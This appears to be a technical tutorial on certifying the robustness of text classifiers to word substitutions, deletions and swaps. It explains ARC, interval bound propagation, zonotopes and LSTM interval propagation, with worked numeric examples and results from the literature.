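# Memoization and abstract interpretation for verifying neural networks over discrete input changes

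## What it means to verify a prediction over every variant of an input

Neural network verification means proving what a trained network does on a whole set of inputs, most of which will never be run. The property to prove is usually robustness, meaning that the network keeps its answer when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In images, these changes are slight shifts in pixel values, which vary continuously, whereas changes to text are discrete, such as replacing, deleting or repeating a word. Two techniques help with proofs about discrete changes. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s to analyze programs, runs a computation on descriptions of sets of values, so that one run covers every value in the set. Memoization stores intermediate results so that they don't have to be recomputed.

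Take a sentiment classifier, a network that reads a film review and labels it positive or negative. A review contains the phrase "to the movie". Suppose that "movie" may become "film" or "movies", and that one of the words "to" and "the" may drop out. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, use this phrase to introduce ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), a method that combines memoization with abstract interpretation. With three choices for the noun and three for the deletion, the phrase has nine variants, the original among them:

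| | "movie" stays | "film" | "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing deleted | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
| "to" deleted | the movie | the film | the movies |
| "the" deleted | to movie | to film | to movies |

With only nine inputs, we can verify the prediction by running the network on each one. This gets harder when every word in the review has alternatives, because the number of variants multiplies with each word.

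The network represents each word as an embedding, a vector of perhaps 300 numbers. It computes a score for each label from these vectors and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how poorly the scores match the correct label.

### Robustness and certificates

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, F for the network and S(x) for the perturbation space, the set of all variants that the permitted changes can produce. Zhang and colleagues call the network robust on (x, y) if

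F(z) = y for every z in S(x).

The original x belongs to S(x), so a network that gets the unchanged input wrong cannot be robust on it.

One can restate this condition as a question about a maximum. Choose a loss L(z, y) that is negative when the network labels z correctly and zero or more when it does not. The cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on never falls below zero, so it will not serve without a shift. A convenient alternative is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, use the same quantity with the sign reversed: they look for the smallest lead of the correct label over any other. In a doctoral thesis that restates the ARC definitions, Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, counts a loss of exactly zero as a wrong answer, which settles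 the case of a tie. The worst case over the perturbation space is then

max L(z, y), taken over all z in S(x),

and the network is robust on (x, y) exactly when this maximum lies below zero.

Finding the maximum exactly may require running the network on every variant, but a proof that every label is correct can use an upper bound instead. Suppose a method computes a number U and guarantees that L(z, y) ≤ U for every z in S(x). If U is negative, then every L(z, y) is negative, so the network labels every variant correctly. This argument, together with the computation of U, is a certificate.

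Suppose the losses of the nine variants of "to the movie" run from −2.1 to −0.4. A method that computes an upper bound of U = −0.1 overestimates the maximum loss by 0.3 but still certifies the prediction, because U is negative. A looser method that computes U = 0.3 cannot certify it, even though the network is right on all nine variants. ARC computes such bounds with intervals, which give a lower and an upper limit for each number inside the network.

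A verification method is sound if its bounds include every output that can occur, so that it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if its failure to certify an input means that the network gets some variant of that input wrong. When an incomplete method fails, Li and colleagues note, either the network is not robust on that input or the bounds are too loose to show that it is. They also distinguish deterministic methods from probabilistic ones, which may certify a non-robust input with some small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

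Trying every variant is a sound and complete verification method whenever the set of variants is finite, but it can take too much computation. More refined complete methods exist for numerical perturbations, but Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, and the methods in their survey do not scale to networks of common size. ARC uses an incomplete method because it is faster.

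An incomplete method can miss many robust predictions, as one row of the 2021 results shows. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary training on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, to train an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. They allowed up to two deletions of stop words (such as "the" and "of") and up to two synonym substitutions. Trying every variant showed that the network was robust on 68.9% of the test sentences, but ARC certified only 4.6%. On the other 64.3%, the network was robust but ARC could not prove it. A low certified percentage for an ordinarily trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network is fragile.

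### A language for permitted changes

A proof about S(x) needs an exact description of S(x), but a list of its sentences soon becomes too long to write down. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) instead describes the set with rules called transformations. Each transformation is a pair T = (φ, f). The match function φ takes a stretch of the input and returns 1 if the rule may apply there and 0 otherwise. The replace function f takes a matched stretch and returns the set of strings that may replace it. In practice, the 2020 paper uses a regular expression for φ. The ARC paper fixes the lengths, so φ takes s symbols and f returns strings of t symbols, where a symbol may be a word or a character.

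Four common changes take the following form, where ε stands for the empty string.

| Change | φ returns 1 for | f returns | s, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | "movie" | {"film", "movies"} | 1, 1 |
| Deletion | "to" and "the" | {ε} | 1, 0 |
| Duplication | any word a | {a a} | 1, 2 |
| Swap of neighbours | any adjacent pair a b | {b a} | 2, 2 |

A specification then attaches a budget to each transformation, the greatest number of times it may apply to one input:

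S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}.

The nine variants above are S("to the movie") for S = {(T_del, 1), (T_sub, 1)}. If the deletion budget were two, the set would also include the one-word variants "movie", "film" and "movies".

To build a variant, one selects non-overlapping stretches of the original input that the match functions accept, at most δᵢ of them for transformation Tᵢ, and simultaneously replaces each with a string from the corresponding replace function. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with "This house is nice". One transformation turns "nice" into "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another swaps two adjacent vowels, and each may be applied at most once. "This huose is pleasant" is a variant, but "This house is plaesant" is not, because the swap would have to act on a word that the substitution put in.

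The rule allows each symbol of the original input to take part in at most one transformation. A3T, the training method in the same paper, depends on this property. The rule also excludes some variants that a reader might expect. If "movie" may be doubled and may also become "film", the variants include "movie movie" and "film" but never "movie film". If a transformation swaps neighbouring words, no word moves more than one place, however large the budget. Including such variants requires a further transformation.

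### How many variants there are

Let a sentence have 20 words with four synonyms each. One substitution can happen in 20 places and four ways, which makes 80 new sentences. Two substitutions can happen in 190 pairs of places and 4² = 16 ways for each pair, which makes 3,040. Up to two substitutions therefore give 1 + 80 + 3,040 = 3,121 variants. In general a sentence of n words with k synonyms each has

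Σ C(n, j) · kʲ, summed over j from 0 to δ,

variants for a budget of δ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of n. If there is no limit, each word has k + 1 options and the count is (k + 1)ⁿ.

| Budget for substitution | Variants (n = 20, k = 4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 3,121 |
| 3 | 76,081 |
| 4 | 1,316,401 |
| no limit | 5²⁰, about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

At a million variants a second, checking the variants in the last row would take about three years for a single sentence. Going from 20 words to 40 multiplies the count for a budget of two by about four, to 12,641, but squares the count when there is no limit.

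Real specifications cover a similar range. For a 56-word review, with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions, Zhang and colleagues counted at most 68,002 variants. The count is this low because they treated only five words as stop words and allowed only the closest synonym for each word. Character-level changes can apply at far more positions. Up to four deletions and two substitutions of neighbouring keys, confined to the first 30 characters of a text, gave 7,499,469 variants. Up to four deletions and one such substitution across a 300-character text gave 20,252,321,116.

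### Edit distance and numerical balls

One older way to describe the neighbourhood of an input uses edit distance. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and an edit-distance ball around an input contains every string within a given number of edits of it. Any S(x) fits inside such a ball. Replacing s symbols with t symbols takes at most max(s, t) edits, so a radius equal to the sum of δᵢ · max(sᵢ, tᵢ) is enough. For "to the movie" that radius is two.

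With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the edit-distance ball around a 20-word sentence contains 199,980 sentences with one word substituted, compared with 80 from the synonym lists. Some of these substitutions replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which should change a sentiment classifier's label. Certifying that the label stays the same across the whole ball is therefore often the wrong goal for word-level changes. It makes more sense for character-level typing errors, because most single edits leave a word recognisable.

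A numerical ball contains every vector whose distance from a centre x₀ is less than a radius ε. Most research on certified robustness has used this description because it suits images, in which a small enough change to every pixel is invisible. It suits words less well, because nearly all points in a ball around the embedding of "movie" do not correspond to any word. The ball must also reach the most distant synonym, so it extends equally far in every other direction. If "movie" sat at 0.10 on a line and "film" at 0.15, a ball around "movie" that included "film" would also reach down to 0.05, and the robustness claim would have to cover any word there.

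POPQORN, a verifier for recurrent networks, accepts only numerical balls, so Zhang and colleagues had to make this conversion to compare ARC with it. They set the radius to the largest distance between a word and any of its synonyms. Deletion and duplication cannot be converted this way because they change the number of vectors, and every point in a ball around an embedded sentence has the same number of vectors as the sentence.

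### When a listed synonym changes the meaning

The proof takes S(x) as given. Whether all the sentences in S(x) deserve the same label is a separate, empirical question, and for synonym lists the evidence gives reason to doubt that they do.

Researchers usually compile the lists automatically. In recent certification work, *S-GBT* (2026) treats a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms and lets every word in the sentence change at once. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, starts from the dictionary database WordNet and adds embedding neighbours and specialist word lists. It reports certified accuracy separately for each number of changed words.

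Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked whether the substitutes from such sources are really synonyms. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but attack programs commonly pool all the senses of a word, so "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" can become "urge", a synonym only in the sense of pushing for something. Of 26,600 replacements that one WordNet-based attack made in news items, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% belonged to another sense. Embedding neighbours did worse, since of 30 candidates for a word, on average about one was a WordNet synonym in any sense, and 27 were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the word.

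These figures probably overstate the problem for certification. Chiang and Lee examined words that an attack had chosen because they helped fool a classifier. They used software to determine each word's sense, and counted a candidate as a synonym only if WordNet listed it. A substitution can also change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. For example, "I highly urge it" is poor English, but few readers would take it for a negative review.

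Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether altered texts keep their labels. They showed original and altered reviews to 378 people and asked whether each text was positive or negative. Readers gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. Agreement varied widely among the nine attack methods in the study. For two methods that use a language model to propose the new words, it was 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For four others, it was between 84.2% and 87.5%, and the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. All the altered texts had already fooled a classifier, so they too are a selected sample. Still, the variation suggests that a list of replacement words can come close to preserving labels, but only if it is built carefully.

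Whether a change preserves meaning also depends on the kind of change. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates altered texts, used a language model to judge 313 pairs of texts. The model judged that meaning was preserved in 74% of word-level changes and in all changes of formatting, normalisation and padding. A language model is a less trustworthy judge than a panel of readers, but one would expect word-level changes to alter meaning more often than the other kinds.

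A certificate remains true when the list has a bad entry, because the network does give every string in S(x) the same label. But if S(x) contains a sentence whose correct label is different, the certificate shows that the network mislabels that sentence. A failed certification also becomes ambiguous, because the counterexample may be a sentence to which the network correctly gives a different label.

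Training can push a network in this direction. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) reports an experiment with BERT, a language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training for stability under synonyms cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. An antonym attack inserts an antonym and succeeds if the model's prediction stays the same when it should change. The rise is modest, and the experiment involved no certificates, but certified training rewards the same kind of stability. The list can also omit paraphrases, which the certificate then does not cover.

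### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers use three measures to judge a network on a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method found a certificate. Exhaustive accuracy is the share for which the network labels every variant correctly, measured by trying them all. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular search for harmful variants. The ARC experiments use HotFlip for this search, which estimates from the gradient of the loss which changes will increase the loss most. An input counts as correct in these experiments if the network correctly classifies the original and the five variants that HotFlip ranks highest.

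For the same network, test set and perturbation space, the three numbers come in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ exhaustive accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The left inequality is soundness. An input with a certificate has no misclassified variants, so it also passes the exhaustive test, though an input that passes may still lack a certificate. The right inequality holds because an attack tries only some of the variants. Any input that passes the exhaustive test therefore survives every attack, but an attack can miss a variant that the model misclassifies. For the ordinary LSTM described earlier, the values were 4.6%, 68.9% and 71.9%, and accuracy on the unchanged sentences was 84.6%.

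The order is most useful when the middle number, exhaustive accuracy, is infeasible to compute. Zhang and colleagues took an LSTM they had trained with ARC and raised the duplication and synonym budgets together from one to five. They computed exhaustive accuracy only up to budgets of three. At five, where the largest perturbation space held about 10¹⁰ variants, certified accuracy was 41.7% and HotFlip accuracy was 67.6%, so the share of sentences on which the network is robust lies within that 26-point range.

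## Bounding outputs with intervals and other abstract domains

Computing the upper bound U by abstract interpretation requires choosing an abstract domain, which is a way to describe sets of inputs. The simplest domain describes a set of vectors by a box, with an interval for each coordinate.

The Cousots' founding paper on abstract interpretation dates from 1977, but interval arithmetic is older than computer science. Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors add up. Researchers first applied it to neural network verification in 2018.

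### Why sound steps give a sound bound

To abstract a set of vectors is to replace it with a box that contains it. For the embeddings of a few words, the smallest such box runs from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate. The join of two boxes is the smallest box that contains both. For example, the join of [0, 1] and [3, 4] is [0, 4], which also contains 2, a point in neither interval. An abstract transformer for a function f is a rule fᵃ that takes a box and returns a box. It is sound if

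f(z) lies in fᵃ(B) for every box B and every z in B.

A composition of sound transformers is also sound. Suppose a network computes g and then f. For any z in B, g(z) lies in the box gᵃ(B) because gᵃ is sound. Because fᵃ is sound on every box, f(g(z)) lies in fᵃ(gᵃ(B)). Repeating this step for each further layer, up to the loss L, gives a single interval that contains the loss of every point in B. The upper end of this interval is U. If B contains the embeddings of every variant in S(x), U is the upper bound that a certificate needs.

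To verify a network this way, we therefore need only one sound rule for each kind of operation in it.

### The interval rules

Researchers call the procedure interval bound propagation (IBP). In the table below, each input x lies between l and u. W⁺ is the weight matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero.

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
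|---|---|---|
| Sum x + y | l + l′ | u + u′ |
| Affine layer Wx + b | W⁺l + W⁻u + b | W⁺u + W⁻l + b |
| Product x · y | smallest of ll′, lu′, ul′, uu′ | largest of the same four |
| Increasing function f(x) | f(l) | f(u) |

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights W and adds constants b. A negative weight swaps the ends of an input's interval, because the largest input then gives the smallest result. Calculating the output intervals takes four matrix-vector products, which Li and colleagues put at the same order of computation as an ordinary run of the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) expresses the same calculation using the centre μ and radius r of each interval: the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r. A large weight therefore widens the interval whatever its sign.

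The product rule needs all four products of the endpoints because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. For [−1, 1] times [−3, −2], the four products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the result is [−3, 3]. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this rule for the gates of LSTMs and a rule for the softmax function in attention layers. The last row of the table covers most activation functions, such as the sigmoid and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

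### From two embeddings to a certified label

Consider the two-word review "great plot", in which "great" may become "superb" and "plot" may become "story". To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding be a single number: 0.8 for "great", 1.0 for "superb", 0.1 for "plot" and 0.3 for "story". The number for the first word, x₁, then lies in [0.8, 1.0], and the number for the second, x₂, lies in [0.1, 0.3]. The network has two hidden neurons:

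h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.8)

Its score for the positive label is 2h₁, and its score for the negative label is h₁ + h₂. The correct label is positive, so the loss is L = (h₁ + h₂) − 2h₁ = h₂ − h₁.

The weight on x₂ in h₁ is negative, so the lower end of h₁'s interval uses the largest x₂ and equals 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The upper end is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and ReLU changes neither. The sum inside h₂ ranges from 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2 to 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3, which ReLU turns into [0, 0.3]. The loss therefore lies between 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The upper bound U = −0.2 is negative, which certifies all four variants.

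| | great plot | great story | superb plot | superb story | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | [0.5, 0.9] |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | [0, 0.3] |
| L | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 | [−0.9, −0.2] |

The largest true loss is −0.3, so the intervals overestimate it by 0.1. This happens because the bound combines the maximum of neuron h₂, 0.3, which occurs only when the first word is "superb", with the minimum of h₁, 0.5, which occurs only when the first word is "great".

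The result also depends on simplifying the loss to h₂ − h₁ before bounding it. Bounding the two scores separately gives [1.0, 1.8] for the positive score and [0.5, 1.2] for the negative score. The upper bound on the loss is then 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and certification fails on the same network.

### Why interval bounds are loose

Like a numerical ball, a box around a few embeddings contains many points that are not words. Suppose that in a two-dimensional embedding, "movie" is at (0, 0) and "film" is at (1, 1). The smallest box around them is the unit square, so a certificate must also cover (0, 1) and (1, 0). With 300 coordinates, two words that differ in all of them span a box with 2³⁰⁰ corners, and only two of those corners are words.

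Jia and colleagues reduced this waste by changing the embeddings. They passed each pretrained word vector through an extra layer and drew the boxes around the outputs, so that training could move a word's substitutes into a shape that a box fits well. Without the extra layer, or with boxes drawn before it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data. They also considered giving all substitutes the same embedding, which would shrink every box to a point. But a word's substitutes have substitutes of their own, and merging them all put 19,122 of the vocabulary's 50,000 words into one class that contained both "good" and "bad".

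Interval arithmetic also ignores that two quantities can depend on the same input. For x in [0, 1], the difference x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 1]. The worked example lost 0.1 this way, because h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₁. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the excess grows from layer to layer, since each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Li and colleagues report that interval bounds become trivial for networks on ImageNet, a large image collection.

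How loose the interval bounds are depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. Albarghouthi describes two theoretical results from 2020 showing that for any robust network, there is another with nearly the same outputs that can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. The construction probably needs a network of exponential size, so it is not practical. Still, the results give some reason to expect that training can produce networks with tight interval bounds.

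### Zonotopes, polyhedra and linear bounds

Zonotopes keep some of the lost dependence by writing every quantity in terms of shared variables. Each quantity takes the form

c₀ + c₁ε₁ + … + cₘεₘ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1].

An x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, so −x is −0.5 − 0.5ε₁ and the two sum to exactly zero. Affine layers need no approximation, because they only scale and add the coefficients. ReLU needs one when its input p can be either negative or positive. If p runs from l to u, the rule encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram and returns

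λp + η + ηε′, where λ = u/(u − l) and η = u(1 − λ)/2.

Here ε′ is a new variable that accounts for the parallelogram's height.

In the worked example, x₁ = 0.9 + 0.1ε₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1ε₂, so h₁ is exactly 0.7 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂. The input to the other ReLU is 0.05 + 0.05ε₁ + 0.2ε₂, which runs from −0.2 to 0.3. This gives λ = 0.6 and η = 0.06, so h₂ becomes 0.09 + 0.03ε₁ + 0.12ε₂ + 0.06ε₃. Subtracting h₁ gives

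L = −0.61 − 0.07ε₁ + 0.22ε₂ + 0.06ε₃,

which is at most −0.61 + 0.35 = −0.26. This improves on the interval bound of −0.2. It also makes no difference now whether we simplify the loss first, because the shared terms cancel when we subtract one score from the other. Zonotopes are not tighter in every respect, however. This one lets h₂ fall to −0.12, a value that ReLU never outputs and that the interval [0, 0.3] excludes.

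Polyhedra describe a set by linear inequalities. For a ReLU with input p and output y, three are enough:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ p and y ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

The inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. Getting a bound from them requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Li and colleagues report that this takes hours to days for a single input on a typical network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

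CROWN and DeepPoly are cheaper because they keep only one lower line and one upper line for each neuron. They substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the bound depends on the input alone. In the example, the upper line for h₂ is 0.6(p + 0.2), with p = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.8. Substitution gives

L ≤ −0.7x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 0.36,

and the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals −0.26. The zonotope gave the same value because the upper edge of its parallelogram is the same line.

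| Description | Kept for each neuron | U in the example | Cost for l layers of w neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers | −0.20 | order of l · w² |
| Zonotopes | coefficients of shared variables | −0.26 | order of l · w³ |
| Linear bounds (CROWN, DeepPoly) | one lower and one upper line | −0.26 | order of l · w³ |
| Triangles | three inequalities | −0.26 | a linear program |
| Every variant, one by one | exact values | −0.30 | one run per variant |

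With 1,000 neurons in a layer, the extra factor of w is 1,000, although zonotope implementations reduce it by dropping some of the shared variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also lists Taylor models, which use polynomials and are tighter but need more computation. Li and colleagues cite a proof that methods which use linear inequalities to relax each ReLU separately cannot do better than the linear program. Even the linear program usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

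### Word and symbol substitutions in 2019

Two groups brought interval bounds to text classification in 2019. Jia and colleagues let every word in a text change at once. For each word, they drew a box around its embedding and those of its substitutes. Each word had at most eight substitutes, chosen from its near neighbours in an embedding space designed to keep antonyms apart, and a language model filtered out those that fit the context poorly. Because each word has its own box, computation grows linearly with the text's length, even though the median film review in the IMDB dataset had 10³¹ variants.

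They tested three networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews: an LSTM, a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors, and a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. They tested two more on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There, only the second sentence could change. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate variants. Certified training, which lowers U during training, made a large difference (all figures are percentages):

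| Data and network | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Attack accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, certified training | Attack accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8 | 9.6 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1 | 7.9 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0 | 6.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3 | 40.5 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4 | 40.3 | 72.4 | 73.7 |

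After certified training, the two measures differ by at most 2.3 points, so they closely bound the exhaustive accuracy. The gap is about 38 points for the ordinarily trained SNLI networks. Certified training also lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews with that network took five seconds, whereas the attack took over three hours.

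Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead limited the number of substitutions to a budget δ. A box cannot express this limit, since a box that allows one change at any position also contains the sentence with every position changed. For a budget of one, they used the convex hull of the original and its single-substitution variants, meaning all weighted averages of these points. For a larger budget, they moved each of these variants δ times as far from the original. If x₀ is the embedded original and p₁, p₂, … are the single-substitution variants, the hull has the corners

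x₀ and x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀) for every m.

This hull contains every variant with k ≤ δ substitutions at different positions, because each such variant is a weighted average of x₀ and the k corners that correspond to its substitutions. Each of these corners has weight 1/δ, and x₀ has the remaining weight.

An affine function on a hull reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners, and an increasing activation function preserves the order of those values. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the first layer at each corner and took the lowest and highest value for each neuron, which gives exact bounds over the hull. They used ordinary intervals for the later layers.

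With a budget of one substitution in the worked example, the hull's corners are "great plot", "superb plot" and "great story". They give h₁ in [0.5, 0.9] and h₂ in [0, 0.2], so U = −0.3, which is the exact maximum. With a budget of two, the corners move to x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 0.5, and U rises to 0.3. The box gives a tighter bound of −0.2 for the same four variants. The hull suits budgets that are small compared with the number of words that can change.

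Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks on SST, the film-review sentences that the ARC experiments also use, and on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic. Words could become synonyms, and characters could become a neighbouring key. They show certified accuracy only as curves but give figures for exhaustive accuracy, again in percent:

| Data and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
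|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 characters | 10.3 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST, 3 words | 69.8 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News, 2 characters | 65.1 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

Adversarial training adds harmful variants found by an attack, here HotFlip, to the training data. On SST characters, it gave an attack accuracy of 74.9%, almost three times the exhaustive accuracy, so HotFlip missed most of the failures. Certified training did much better there but lowered accuracy on unchanged sentences by 5.6 points. The interval check needed two runs of the network per sentence, compared with up to 1,436,026 for trying every variant. But the bounds were very loose on networks without certified training.

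Both papers give early results on small networks and cover only substitutions. Jia and colleagues named insertion and deletion as future work.

### Interval bounds in 2025 and 2026

Intervals remain the standard choice for certified training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that interval-based methods currently give the best results, despite their loose bounds. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), intervals are easier to optimise during training, whereas tighter linear bounds are preferred for complete verifiers, which split a problem into many cases.

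Kaulen and colleagues tuned each training method across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that the gains of recent years were much smaller than claimed, especially for larger perturbations. Their benchmarks use images, so the results are only indirect evidence about text.

Researchers have also applied intervals to training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) puts an interval around each network parameter to bound the models that training could produce if, for example, someone had tampered with the data. According to the paper, interval matrix operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones.

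### Rounding errors

The soundness proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so even the order of additions can change a result. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. The computed U may therefore be just below zero when the true bound is just above it, and rounding inside the network can change a label when two scores are almost equal.

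Floating-point errors can invalidate a certificate. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims for a pretrained network. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a misclassified image within a radius certified as safe.

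To account for floating-point rounding error, verifiers usually round each interval's lower end down and its upper end up, so the interval still contains the exact result. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* does this with PyInterval, a library for interval arithmetic. This outward rounding covers errors in the verifier's own calculation, but Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must also allow for rounding in the network it checks. Many verifiers did not model rounding accurately when Jia and Rinard wrote, and research on the problem continues. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses it for another family of certificates.

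A related safeguard is to check the bounds with separate software. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test bounds from an outside verifier. It accepts a bound that is looser than its own and rejects a tighter one unless it can prove that the tighter bound holds.

Rounding is probably less dangerous for word substitutions than for images. An attacker can search a continuous range of images for one whose loss is almost exactly zero, but a text has a finite number of variants, and one of them would have to fall that close to zero by chance. This reasoning does not hold for a network built to mislead the verifier.

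## Carrying the bounds through a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and applies the same calculation at every position. It carries a vector, the hidden state, from each position to the next, so the final label can depend on any word in the text. To bound the loss over all variants, we pass intervals through this calculation once per word. Each step starts from the previous step's intervals, including any excess width.

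### One LSTM step on intervals

The hidden state of an LSTM (long short-term memory network) consists of two vectors, the cell c and the output h. At position t, the network combines the word's embedding xₜ with the previous output hₜ₋₁ to compute three gates and a candidate:

| Vector | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | the fraction of the old cell that remains |
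| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | the fraction of the candidate that enters the cell |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | the new content |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | the fraction of tanh(cₜ) that becomes output |

Training sets the matrices W and V and the constants b, which are the same at every position. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The network then updates its hidden state, multiplying vectors coordinate by coordinate:

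cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

To run this step on intervals, we start with a box for xₜ that contains the word and its substitutes, and the boxes for hₜ₋₁ and cₜ₋₁ from the previous position. The affine rule gives an interval for each sum inside the parentheses. Both σ and tanh are increasing, so applying them to the endpoints of these intervals gives the intervals for the gates and the candidate. The product and sum rules then give a box for the new cell state.

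Suppose that in one coordinate the forget gate lies in [0.4, 0.6], the old cell in [−1, 2], the input gate in [0.5, 0.7] and the candidate in [−0.2, 0.4]. The contributions of the old cell and the new word are

[0.4, 0.6] · [−1, 2] = [−0.6, 1.2]

[0.5, 0.7] · [−0.2, 0.4] = [−0.14, 0.28],

so the new cell lies in [−0.74, 1.48]. Applying tanh gives roughly [−0.63, 0.90], and an output gate in [0.3, 0.5] puts the output in roughly [−0.31, 0.45].

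The hidden state before the first word is a fixed vector, usually zero, so its intervals have no width. Every rule in the step is sound, so the boxes at each later position contain the hidden state of every variant. After the last word, the remaining layers turn the box for h into the bound U.

### How the intervals widen from word to word

Whether the intervals grow depends largely on the forget gate. The old cell's interval in the example was 3 wide. Because it contains zero, the product with the forget gate multiplies its width by the gate's upper end, 0.6. The new word adds 0.42:

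0.6 · 3 + 0.42 = 2.22.

If the gates and the candidate had the same intervals at every position, the width would fall towards 0.42/(1 − 0.6) = 1.05. Any excess width from an early word is multiplied by 0.6 at each step, so less than 1% of it remains after ten words. If the gate's upper bound were 0.95, the limit would be 8.4, and 60% of the excess would remain after ten words. If the bound were exactly 1, which the sigmoid approaches but never reaches, the width would grow by 0.42 with every word and none of the excess would disappear.

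A forget gate below one can still widen the cell's interval if the gate's own value is uncertain and the cell's value is far from zero. For example, [0.4, 0.6] · [4, 5] = [1.6, 3.0], which increases the width from 1 to 1.4. The gates also depend on the previous output hₜ₋₁, so wide intervals for it can stretch the forget gate's interval to nearly [0, 1]. The output always stays between −1 and 1, but an interval almost that wide is useless for certification.

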